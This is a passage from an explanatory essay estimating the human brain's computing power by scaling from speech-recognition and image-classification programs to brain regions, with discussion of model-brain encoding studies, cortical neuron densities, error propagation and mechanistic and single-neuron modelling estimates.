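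The same recordings show that the speech regions were also active while the patients were talking. Activity in the superior temporal gyrus rose about 300 milliseconds before a patient began a word and again about 200 milliseconds after it. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the first rise to planning the word and the second to the patients hearing their own voices, neither of which a recogniser does.

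A speech recogniser has to write down every word, including the "um" or repeated phrase that a listener barely notices, and it has to choose between "their" and "there". It can do this all day. Most people can't type as fast as others talk, and they tend to remember the gist of a conversation rather than its exact words.

### Which way does each mismatch push the estimate?

Suppose that a region makes up a share r of the brain, and that the program does a share s of the region's work. Then

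whole-brain estimate = machine-task cost / (r × s)

For speech, Drexler uses r = 1% and s = 10%, which give 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for a recogniser that needs 15 GFLOP/s. Ignoring the region's other jobs would set s to 100% and give 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, ten times too low if Drexler is right. If transcription is only 1% of the region's work, the estimate should be 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. When the region does work that the program doesn't, the estimate is therefore too low unless the brain fraction is reduced to match.

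Jobs can share tissue, so s need not be tiny even though the region has a long list of other jobs. Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, trained a network both to recognise words and to identify musical genres, and tried splitting it into two branches at different points. Two fully separate networks had nearly twice as many parameters as a network that split only at the end. A network that shared its first seven layers and then split into two branches of five did about as well as the separate ones.

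If the brain shares early processing in the same way, the tissue needed for speech overlaps with the tissue needed for music, and the fractions of the brain needed for each job add up to more than 100%. Drexler's brain fraction is based on a hypothetical neural system that does only transcription. That system would still need the shared tissue, so all of that tissue counts toward the fraction. This makes 10% easier to believe than it would be if each job had its own area of cortex.

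If the program does work that the brain region doesn't, the estimate will be too high. Spelling can't raise it much, because the part of Whisper large that writes the text accounts for about 18 of the model's 93 GFLOP/s. Removing that part completely would lower the estimate by only about a fifth.

A wasteful program also makes the estimate too high. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way of doing a task may not resemble how the brain or current AI does it, so nobody can tell how far a program is from the minimum by looking at it. The only reliable sign of waste is another program that does the job as well with less arithmetic. Parakeet matches Whisper's accuracy in English with about a sixth of the arithmetic, and another program might use even less.

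Waste in the brain is harder to deal with. If neurons everywhere use twice as much activity as their jobs require, a mechanistic estimate, which counts that activity, will be twice as high as it should be. The part-to-whole estimate doesn't change, because the region's share of the brain's activity stays the same. It goes wrong only if the waste is uneven. If the speech regions alone were wasteful, they would take up too large a fraction of the brain, and the estimate would be too low for the rest.

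### Comparing speech programs with brain recordings

If a recogniser and the auditory cortex process sound in similar ways, activity inside the program should help predict activity in the brain. Researchers play the same sounds to people and to a program, then fit a formula that predicts the brain signals from the program's internal numbers. They test the formula on sounds they left out of the fitting.

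Kell and colleagues compared the brain with a network that had to identify which of 587 words came in the middle of a two-second clip with background noise. The network recognised words about as well as 18 human listeners, and the same kinds of noise made both less accurate. Eight people then heard 165 everyday sounds in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks the blood oxygen that rises where neurons are active. For a typical small block of auditory cortex, the network explained 69.9% of the variation in response between sounds, after correcting for measurement noise. An older model made of fixed sound filters explained 55.1%. The network's middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and its later layers best predicted those in the surrounding areas, which suggests that the network and the brain process sound in a similar order.

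That result doesn't hold for every good audio program. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 models, including a version of Deep Speech 2, against scans of 28 people who heard the same 165 sounds. Most models beat the fixed filters, but some state-of-the-art models predicted the responses much less well than the rest. Models trained on speech in background noise did better than those trained on speech in quiet, and models trained on several tasks at once did best overall. That is what you would expect if the auditory cortex does several jobs, usually in noisy places.

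Whisper has since become a common choice for such studies. In the hospital study, surgeons had placed electrodes on the patients' brains to find the source of their epilepsy. Goldstein and colleagues used 644 of these electrodes to record brain activity during about 100 hours of conversation, half of it listening and half speaking. They then predicted the signal at each electrode from a weighted sum of Whisper's internal numbers. While the patients listened, the sound-processing half of Whisper predicted activity better than chance at 186 electrodes, and the text-writing half did so at 135. The sound-processing half worked better in the superior temporal gyrus, and the text-writing half worked better in frontal areas that handle language. The best correlations reached 0.50, so Whisper accounted for about a quarter of the variation at those electrodes. Some of the remaining variation is noise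 that no program could predict.

*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 1,330 electrodes across nine people as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Of the six layers in the sound-processing half of a small Whisper model, the fourth best predicted the recordings, though its lead over the fifth could be due to chance. The highest average correlation for any brain region was 0.32, from a single electrode, and the next was 0.31, from four electrodes in the auditory cortex.

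Whisper also misses some of what the brain responds to. Anderson, Davis and Lalor (2024), in *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*, used Whisper's internal numbers to predict signals from electrodes on the scalp. These predictions were better than those from simple measures such as changes in the sound's loudness or how unexpected each word was. But adding those two measures improved the predictions further, so Whisper's internal numbers hadn't captured all the information in them.

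### Why good predictions don't show equal computing

These studies support the idea that recognisers and speech regions do overlapping work, at least in turning sound into words, but they can't supply the number that the brain estimate needs. A correlation of 0.50 doesn't show that Whisper does a quarter of the tissue's work, or that it does as much computing as the tissue.

Two systems can produce the same results with very different amounts of work. A program can calculate 7 times 1,000 with one multiplication or with about a thousand additions, and the output of either version perfectly predicts the output of the other.

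The measurements are also coarse. Functional MRI reduces the response of many thousands of neurons to one number per sound, and an electrode records the combined activity of the neurons near it. A small program can predict these combined signals without doing what the individual neurons do. The Whisper model in the hospital study was the "tiny" version, judging by the size of its layers, and needs only about 1.5 GFLOP/s. A high correlation doesn't show that the model and the brain region do equal amounts of computing. If it did, a large part of the speech cortex would do only about 1.5 GFLOP/s of computing, which hardly anyone believes.

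A program can predict brain activity without doing the right task. Kell and colleagues tested their network before training, when its parameters were random and it couldn't recognise any words. It predicted brain activity less well than the fixed filters did, but it still explained a substantial part of the variation. In the hospital study, GPT-2, an early language model that works only with text, gave similar results to the text-writing half of Whisper.

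A program's activity can match a brain region's for reasons unrelated to shared processing. *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* tested SoundNet, a network that processes only sound, on scans of people who were watching a television series. SoundNet predicted activity in most of the cortex, with fairly good results in the visual cortex. The likely explanation is that sights and sounds go together on television; for example, a door slams when somebody leaves the room.

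The score depends on the conversion formula too. Ciferri and colleagues used three formulas on the same layer of the same Whisper model, so Whisper's computation was the same each time. In one part of the right auditory cortex, a weighted sum of Whisper's average activity gave a correlation of 0.10. Keeping the timing of that activity raised it to 0.17, and replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised it to 0.22.

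Goldstein and colleagues give two possible interpretations of their results. The formula may translate between two different codes for language, or Whisper and the brain may share principles for processing it. They lean towards the second, partly because such a simple formula works so well. Google Research's *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations*, which sums up five years of this work, also describes the internal representations of programs and brains as similar. Even if that is right, a program and a brain can need very different amounts of arithmetic to produce similar representations.

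### Adding a language model

The two jobs become more alike if the speech recogniser passes its transcript to a language model that interprets what the speaker means. Together, the recogniser and the language model cover much more of what the speech regions do, so the comparison depends less on guessing how small a share of the regions' work transcription is.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The podcast in the 2026 study had 5,137 words in 30 minutes, or 2.9 a second, and the hospital conversations averaged about 2.3. If three words make about four tokens, these rates equal three to four tokens a second. The example uses four.

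The cost depends on the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model these are only a small part of the total. The example assumes 40 billion, a round number chosen for illustration. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the model needs

2 × 4 × 10^10 × 4 = 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s

or 320 GFLOP/s. This leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small in a short conversation. Adding 15 GFLOP/s for the recogniser makes 335 GFLOP/s.

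The matching tissue is the superior temporal gyrus together with the left language network, about 2.3% to 4.7% of the brain by volume. If the two programs did everything that tissue does, the whole brain would be equivalent to between 7 × 10^12 and 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But they still can't locate a voice, detect sarcasm in its tone or permanently learn a new word, so a smaller fraction is needed. Drexler's 1% for translation is a reasonable choice, since translation also involves meaning, and it gives 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

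The next table repeats the calculation for a model a tenth of the size and one ten times larger.

| Active parameters | Cost with the recogniser | Whole brain, if the fraction is 4.7% | If it is 2.3% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 47 GFLOP/s | 10^12 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| 40 billion | 335 GFLOP/s | 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
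| 400 billion | 3,215 GFLOP/s | 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s |

For transcription alone, dividing the program's 15 GFLOP/s by a brain fraction of 0.1% gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Adding the 40-billion-parameter model raises the program's computation 22-fold and the brain fraction 10- to 47-fold, so the new estimates range from about half the old one to a little over twice it. This agreement is partly luck, because the estimates would not have agreed if the model had been a different size.

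The estimate should use the smallest model that can follow a conversation as well as a person, but nobody seems to have established how large that is. A large language model is probably more than the job needs. It can also write code and recall facts on more subjects than any one person knows, while people rely on regions outside the language network for much of their reasoning and general knowledge. Attributing all of the model's computation to the speech regions therefore makes the estimate too high. Leaving out the jobs that the programs still don't do lowers the estimate, and the 1% column may not allow enough for those jobs.

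Every figure in the table is below 1 PFLOP/s, but adding understanding makes Drexler's conclusion easier to reverse. With the 40-billion-parameter model, the brain and Drexler's machine are equal if the brain fraction is 0.034%, or about 0.45 cubic centimetres of tissue. That is less than the volume of the primary auditory cortex, and it would have to transcribe speech and follow its meaning as well as the programs do. With 400 billion parameters, the threshold rises to 0.32%, or 4.3 cubic centimetres, which is still small for the job but no longer absurdly so.

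## Can one region stand for the whole brain?

Dividing a program's computation by a brain fraction assumes that a unit of brain tissue does about the same amount of computing wherever it is. To see how much an error here would matter, let k be the computing that an average unit of brain does, divided by the computing that a unit of the chosen region does. Then

whole-brain estimate = k × machine-task cost / brain fraction

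Every estimate so far has assumed that k is 1. k would have to be about 67 for the speech estimate of 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s to reach the 1 PFLOP/s of Drexler's machine. k can be measured per gram, per cubic centimetre or per neuron, but brain tissue varies too much for k to be 1 on all three measures.

### Is the cortex the same throughout?

The best reason to expect k to be near 1, at least within the cortex, is that all parts of the cortex start out much alike. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the developing cortex as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Some of the structures that later distinguish areas, such as the columns in the visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye, form partly in response to neural activity. Anatomists also traditionally believed that the number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortical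 surface is the same everywhere except in the primary visual cortex. According to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, most models of cortical development and evolution have assumed this.

Experiments on newborn hamsters and ferrets tested how far one brain area can stand in for another. At birth, the fibres that will carry sensory signals from the thalamus to the cortex have not yet arrived there. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers took advantage of this timing. They destroyed the surface layers of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the pathway that carries sound signals to the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which sends its signals to the auditory cortex.

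In a later experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay in the thalamus, which left them relying mainly on the new route. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

*Against cortical reorganisation* accepts that the auditory cortex produced the animals' responses to light but denies that it had taken on a new function. Noticing a light requires only signal detection, which the auditory cortex may do for any input. This cautious reading is nearly as useful for the brain estimate as the bolder one, because if k = 1 we would expect the auditory and visual areas to share a computation. But telling a light from a sound takes very little computing, so the experiment can't show whether the two areas have equal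 capacity. It also involved only the primary sensory cortex, in animals that had surgery soon after birth.

### Neurons are not evenly spread

Anatomists have since found that the cortex is less uniform than they once thought. For *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues cut the cortex of a 65-year-old woman's right hemisphere into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick. They separated the grey matter from the white, broke the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, and counted the neurons in samples of it.

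| Part of the cortex | Neurons per milligram of grey matter | Share of cortical grey matter | Share of cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | 17,700 | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| Temporal | 18,000 | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Parietal | 25,400 | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Occipital, including V1 | 39,000 | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| V1 (primary visual cortex) alone | 58,200 | not given | not given |

Density varied about fivefold between single slices. The slices came from only one person's hemisphere, and some tissue stuck to the blade, but the pattern fits other primates. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* reports that density rises towards the back of the cortex in seven species, and *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* cites a study of four species that found the highest density in V1.

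The correction is small for the speech regions. Their earlier neuron counts used the average neuron density of the cortex, but the temporal cortex has only about 84% of that density. The central part of the superior temporal gyrus therefore has about 390 million neurons instead of 460 million, which is still close to 0.5% of the brain's total.

The bigger problem is interpreting differences in density. Sparser neurons tend to be larger, with larger branches for receiving signals, and each may do more computing. If equal volumes of cortex do equal computing, a neuron in V1 does about a third as much as one in the temporal cortex. If each neuron does the same amount instead, V1 does about three times as much per cubic centimetre as the temporal cortex. Either way, switching between these areas changes the estimate by a factor of about three, far less than 67.

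The mix of cell types also differs between regions. Ribeiro and colleagues found 2.6 non-neuronal cells, mostly glia, per neuron in the temporal cortex, but only 1.3 in V1. Glia support neurons and may also process some information. This difference probably matters little, though, because Carlsmith cites an estimate that each non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Differences between types of neuron could matter more. They matter a great deal in the retina, whose neurons have been catalogued more thoroughly than the brain's.

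The retina also has fewer connections and less feedback than the cortex, and is probably less able to change with experience. Carlsmith thinks this last difference may mean brain tissue does more computing than retinal tissue. Even so, several retina specialists he consulted were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

### The cerebellum and the white matter

The cerebellum has four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so it dominates any estimate that scales by neuron count. If a recogniser needing 15 GFLOP/s does a tenth of the work of the superior temporal gyrus, and the gyrus has 0.5% of the brain's neurons, then scaling by neurons gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, including 2.4 × 10^13 for the cerebellum. Scaling by volume gives 1.4 × 10^13, including only about 1.4 × 10^12 for the cerebellum. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 17 for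 the cerebellum but only two for the cortex.

The lower figure for the cerebellum seems more believable. About 50 billion of its neurons are granule cells, which are small and have comparatively few synapses. The whole cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. Treating a granule cell as equal to a cortical neuron probably makes the estimate too high.

An estimate could also leave out the cerebellum. A very few people are born without one, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though other researchers dispute the most striking cases. Carlsmith included it because he wants a figure that covers everything the brain can do, and tasks such as surgery or calligraphy may depend on it.

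Scaling by volume is also a problem because much of the brain is white matter, which carries signals between neurons but contains few of them. The hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues examined had 276 cubic centimetres of grey matter and 222 of white. If the other hemisphere was similar, white matter makes up about a third of an average brain. Computers also have to move numbers, but FLOP/s don't count that work. If white matter does no computing, k is about two-thirds and the whole-brain estimate falls by a third.

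Grey matter also relies on this wiring more in some places than others. In the same hemisphere, the fraction of neurons that send fibres through the white matter was highest at the front of the brain and fell towards the back. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* notes that larger brains have proportionally more white matter, so volume is a worse guide to computing in people than in small animals.

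### How active is the rest of the brain?

A region's share of the brain's volume can differ from its share of the work the brain is doing at a given moment. Drexler's comparison with mixture-of-experts networks shows how much this can matter. A network with 100 equal experts might run four at a time, each using 1 GFLOP/s. Each active expert makes up 1% of the network, so scaling by size gives 100 GFLOP/s for the whole network. Scaling by the expert's 25% share of the current work gives the correct figure of 4 GFLOP/s.

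In the same way, someone who measures a busy brain region and scales by volume will overestimate the whole brain's activity. Drexler adjusts Moravec's estimate for this reason. He presumes an active retina works harder than typical brain tissue of the same volume, so he lowers the whole-brain figure from 10^14 to less than 10^13 operations a second. In effect he sets k below 0.1, but he offers no measurement to support this.

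A rough check based on energy use doesn't support a tenfold difference. Carlsmith uses figures from Rahul Sarpeshkar in which the brain consumes about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina and weighs about 4,000 times as much, so the two use about the same energy per gram. Energy is an imperfect measure of activity, since neurons need a good deal of it just to stay ready to fire. By another estimate Carlsmith cites, only about 26% of the cortex's energy goes to producing spikes and recovering from them. At that share, tissue with ten times the normal spiking would still use more than three times the normal energy. The estimate for the retina is also uncertain, because it starts from the energy use of light-sensitive cells in the dark.

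### Vision as a test case

If the constant-ratio assumption is right, an estimate that starts from vision should agree with one that starts from speech. Image classifiers seem like a good starting point for the vision estimate because they resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Units in their early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons in V1 do. In one study of monkeys, a classifier's unit activations explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in V1's activity, slightly more than a network trained directly on the recordings did.

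Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, which needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. Its top five guesses include the right label for about 95% of images, roughly the human rate on the same test. For the brain, he relies on neuron counts. A 1995 estimate puts human V1 at about 300 million neurons, but he suspects from recent counts in chimpanzees that this is up to ten times too low. He therefore assumes that V1 has between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons, and the whole visual cortex between 1% and 10%.

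The estimate requires two more numbers, both of which he regards as guesses. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity used for tasks like classifying images. The other is how much more computing the program would need to classify images as well as a person in every respect.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain | Extra computing for the program | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
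| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The factor of 10 allows for the eye's finer resolution. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The factor of 100 is roughly how much more computation it takes to run a much larger classifier that is more accurate on unfamiliar photographs. When researchers tested earlier programs on everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the programs' accuracy fell by 40 to 45%. Carlsmith says he pulled the last factor of 10 "out of thin air".

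He gives these results little weight partly because classifying images is only part of what the visual cortex does. Some of its activity is unrelated to the image. In mice, the primary visual cortex (V1) also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. In a study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of them.

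It may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It is also unclear which visual task to use for the comparison. A program that locates every object in a picture can need 300 times as much computing per image as EfficientNet-B2, and locating objects is arguably closer to what people do when they look around.

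He does see slight evidence that his mechanistic range, which tops out at 10^17 FLOP/s, isn't far too low. To get a whole-brain figure well above that, you have to assume that matching just 1% of V1 would take a program about a thousand times the size of EfficientNet-B2, which he finds unlikely.

### From area V1 to the whole brain

The forum post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* matches the whole of V1 with CoAtNet-7, a classifier with 2.5 billion parameters that needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, that is 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The post gives V1 a volume of 11 cubic centimetres, about 1% of the brain, and 280 million neurons, about 0.3% of the brain's total. Scaling by neuron count gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Scaling by volume would give 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

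The neuron count is probably too low. At the density Ribeiro and colleagues measured, 11 cubic centimetres of V1 would hold about 640 million neurons, which is near one of the chimpanzee counts. Using 640 million lowers the estimate to about 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the volume-based estimate.

The choice of program matters far more. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. If the post had used EfficientNet-B2 and changed nothing else, its estimate for the whole brain would be only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

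The author eventually rejects the post's main assumption, that a program already does V1's job. The eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light, while the program works with about 250,000 pixels. The visual system also has to follow movement and combine the blurred fragments it receives as the eyes dart about. These omissions make the estimate too low. But the program also names objects, which the brain does with help from areas beyond V1, and leaving those areas out makes the estimate too high.

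### Why do speech and vision disagree?

| Estimate | Machine-task cost | Brain fraction | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, with a modern recogniser | 15 GFLOP/s | 0.1% | 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Vision, Drexler | 10 GFLOP/s | 0.1% | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Vision, Carlsmith's middle estimate | 1,000 GFLOP/s | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Vision, forum post | 26,000 GFLOP/s | 0.33% | 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

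The two higher vision estimates are about 70 to 700 times the speech estimate. Unequal tissue can't easily explain the gap, since measured density varies within the cortex by only about threefold to fivefold. Most of the gap comes from the computing figures used for the machine tasks. Carlsmith multiplies his program's computing by 100 to cover what people can do and the program can't, while the speech estimate makes no such allowance. Without that factor, his middle estimate would be 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, a range that includes the speech figure. The forum post has a high computing figure for its machine task because it uses a very large classifier.

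A fairer comparison would use an efficient program for each sense and assume that each program does a tenth of its region's work. Scaling up by neuron count then gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s from speech and 10^12 to 10^13 from vision, so the vision estimate is now 3 to 30 times lower than the speech estimate instead of higher. Visual neurons may each do less computing, which would fit their small size, or classifying images may be a smaller part of the visual cortex's work than transcription is of the speech regions' work. Nobody can tell these explanations apart while the tenth is a guess in both cases.

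Differences in tissue therefore threaten Drexler's conclusion less than differences in the task do. Carlsmith made a 100-fold allowance for vision. If matching human hearing took 100 times the computing of today's recognisers, the speech estimate would rise to 1.5 PFLOP/s, more than the capacity of Drexler's machine, even with k equal to 1.

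## Why do estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely?

AI Impacts has collected estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Some of this range comes from disagreement about facts, such as how often neurons fire. More of it comes from people using the same unit to answer different questions. But even one method applied to one question can give a wide range, as the speech comparison does.

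### How errors combine in the speech estimate

If transcribing speech takes between 10^9 and 10^11 FLOP/s, and the fraction of the brain that does it is between 10^-3 and 10^-1, then dividing the first by the second gives between 10^10 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

On a logarithmic scale, which counts powers of ten, division becomes subtraction:

log(whole-brain estimate) = log(machine-task cost) − log(brain fraction)

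Each input spans two powers of ten, and the result spans four. The uncertainties add even though the logarithms are subtracted, because the estimated computing requirement may be too high while the fraction is too low.

The result reaches the ends of that range only if both inputs are at their extremes, which is unlikely if the two errors are independent. The usual way of combining independent errors gives a width of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 powers of ten, or about 4 × 10^10 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But the errors are probably linked. A program that does more of a region's work tends to need more computing and also matches a larger fraction of the brain, so the two changes partly cancel. Adding a language model to the recogniser raised both inputs at least tenfold but changed the estimate by only about a factor of two.

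With these round numbers, the two inputs contribute equally to the uncertainty. The evidence about real programs and real brains is less balanced, and splitting the brain fraction into its two parts makes this clear:

| Input | Plausible range | Width in powers of ten | Share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leading recogniser | 15 to 100 GFLOP/s | 0.8 | 12% |
| Speech regions' share of brain volume | 1.1% to 8.2% | 0.9 | 14% |
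| Transcription's share of those regions' work | 1% to 100% | 2.0 | 74% |

Setting all three inputs to their extremes now gives a range of 2 × 10^11 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Treating their errors as independent narrows it to about 9 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^14. Nearly three-quarters of the squared error comes from the input that nobody has measured, so knowing the other two exactly would shrink this narrower range only from 2.3 powers of ten to 2.

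### What each method estimates

The alternatives to a part-to-whole estimate start from the brain's cells, its energy supply or the traffic between its neurons.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part-to-whole, from speech | How much computing is enough, if the rest of the brain is like its speech regions? | 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Mechanistic | How much computing would a model of the brain's signalling need to perform the brain's tasks? | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
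| Simulation | How much computing would it take to reproduce the brain's biology at a chosen level of detail? | 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' electrical behaviour, 10^25 with metabolism |
| Energy limit | How many irreversible operations could the brain's energy pay for, at most? | about 10^22 a second |
| Communication | How fast are computers that move signals around at the brain's rate? | 9 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

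The mechanistic range comes from Carlsmith, and the simulation figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

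### Counting spikes and synapses

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can represent this with one addition, so the simplest mechanistic estimate counts one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse.

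Carlsmith assumes that each of the brain's synapses receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second on average, so

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses a second

At one FLOP each, that is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. His upper allowance of 100 FLOP each raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s. Rahul Sarpeshkar had allowed 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the other 60 FLOP covers anything the simple model misses.

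Neurons' average firing rate is lower than many people assume. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he estimated the true average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings from living brains often give higher rates, perhaps because researchers find active neurons more easily than quiet ones.

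Two older estimates used nearly the same method but differ, mostly because they assumed different firing rates. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron and one spike a second, and got 10^15. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 spikes a second and 5 bits per spike, and got about 10^17.

*More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired chips, uses a firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and the same range of synapse counts. It puts the brain's efficiency at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations a second per watt. At 20 watts, that is 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations a second, within Carlsmith's range for one FLOP per spike.

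The speech estimate of 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s is close to the bottom of that range, at 0.015 to 1.5 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. The lower figure could make sense if neurons represent a number by how fast they fire, because it would then take several spikes to convey one number, and a program could do the same work with a single multiplication and addition.

### Updating every synapse all the time

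Counting only spikes keeps the estimate low. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses once a millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, only one in every 1,000 to 10,000 of those updates handles a spike.

Sandberg and Bostrom generally count this way, which helps explain why even their spiking-neuron figure is above Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Carlsmith also thinks their figure of 10^18 doesn't match their own method. Elsewhere they multiply the number of components by the FLOP per update and the updates per second, and 10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 updates per second would be 10^19.

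Both ways of counting are valid, but they suit different goals. Reproducing the voltage of every cell at every moment may require the constant updates, but a program that only has to reproduce the brain's outputs can probably skip most of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that process events as they happen instead of updating everything, which also reduces the traffic between chips.

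### What does it take to imitate one neuron?

Beyond the computation at its synapses, each neuron combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Carlsmith allows another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for this. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents that make a neuron fire, 10,000 times a second for every neuron. He thinks that is more detail than the brain's tasks require. Several of the experts he consulted expected learning to roughly double the total.

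The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. The simulated neuron was a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron that receives its inputs through long branches called dendrites. Given the spikes arriving at 1,278 inputs, the network needed seven layers to predict the cell's voltage and output spikes well at millisecond precision.

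Carlsmith calculated that the network does about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, per millisecond of activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, more than the speech recogniser Parakeet needs to transcribe speech. If all 10^11 neurons in the brain needed as much, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effects depend on the cell's voltage. When Beniaguev's group removed these effects, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate the cell. This suggests that dendrites do much more than add up their inputs.

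Reproducing this extra work should arguably take little added computation, provided the simple neuron used for comparison also handles every input at every time step. A dendrite is shaped like a tree, so each branch combines only the inputs that reach it and passes the result towards the cell body. In an example of Carlsmith's, a neuron that just adds 1,000 inputs requires 1,010 FLOP per time step. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each of which transforms its own total, raises this to 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the requirement would rise only about elevenfold. Compared with a program that does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, however, updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

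Beniaguev's group also showed only that their network was big enough. They said a much smaller one might do, and released their data so that others could look for it. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller model. It keeps about 20 internal quantities that fade at different speeds, as some of a neuron's states do, and updates them with a small neural network. With 53,000 parameters instead of about 10 million, it reached the accuracy that Beniaguev's group had called good enough. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendrite's branches do, needed only about 8,000 parameters.

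The design of Spieler and colleagues' models allows a rough calculation of the computing power needed for a whole brain, which they don't estimate themselves. At two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, the larger model takes about 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. The smaller one takes about 2 × 10^7, including some extra arithmetic to track the fading signal at each synapse.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
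|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI, run every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Fading-memory model with branches | about 20 million | 2 × 10^18 |
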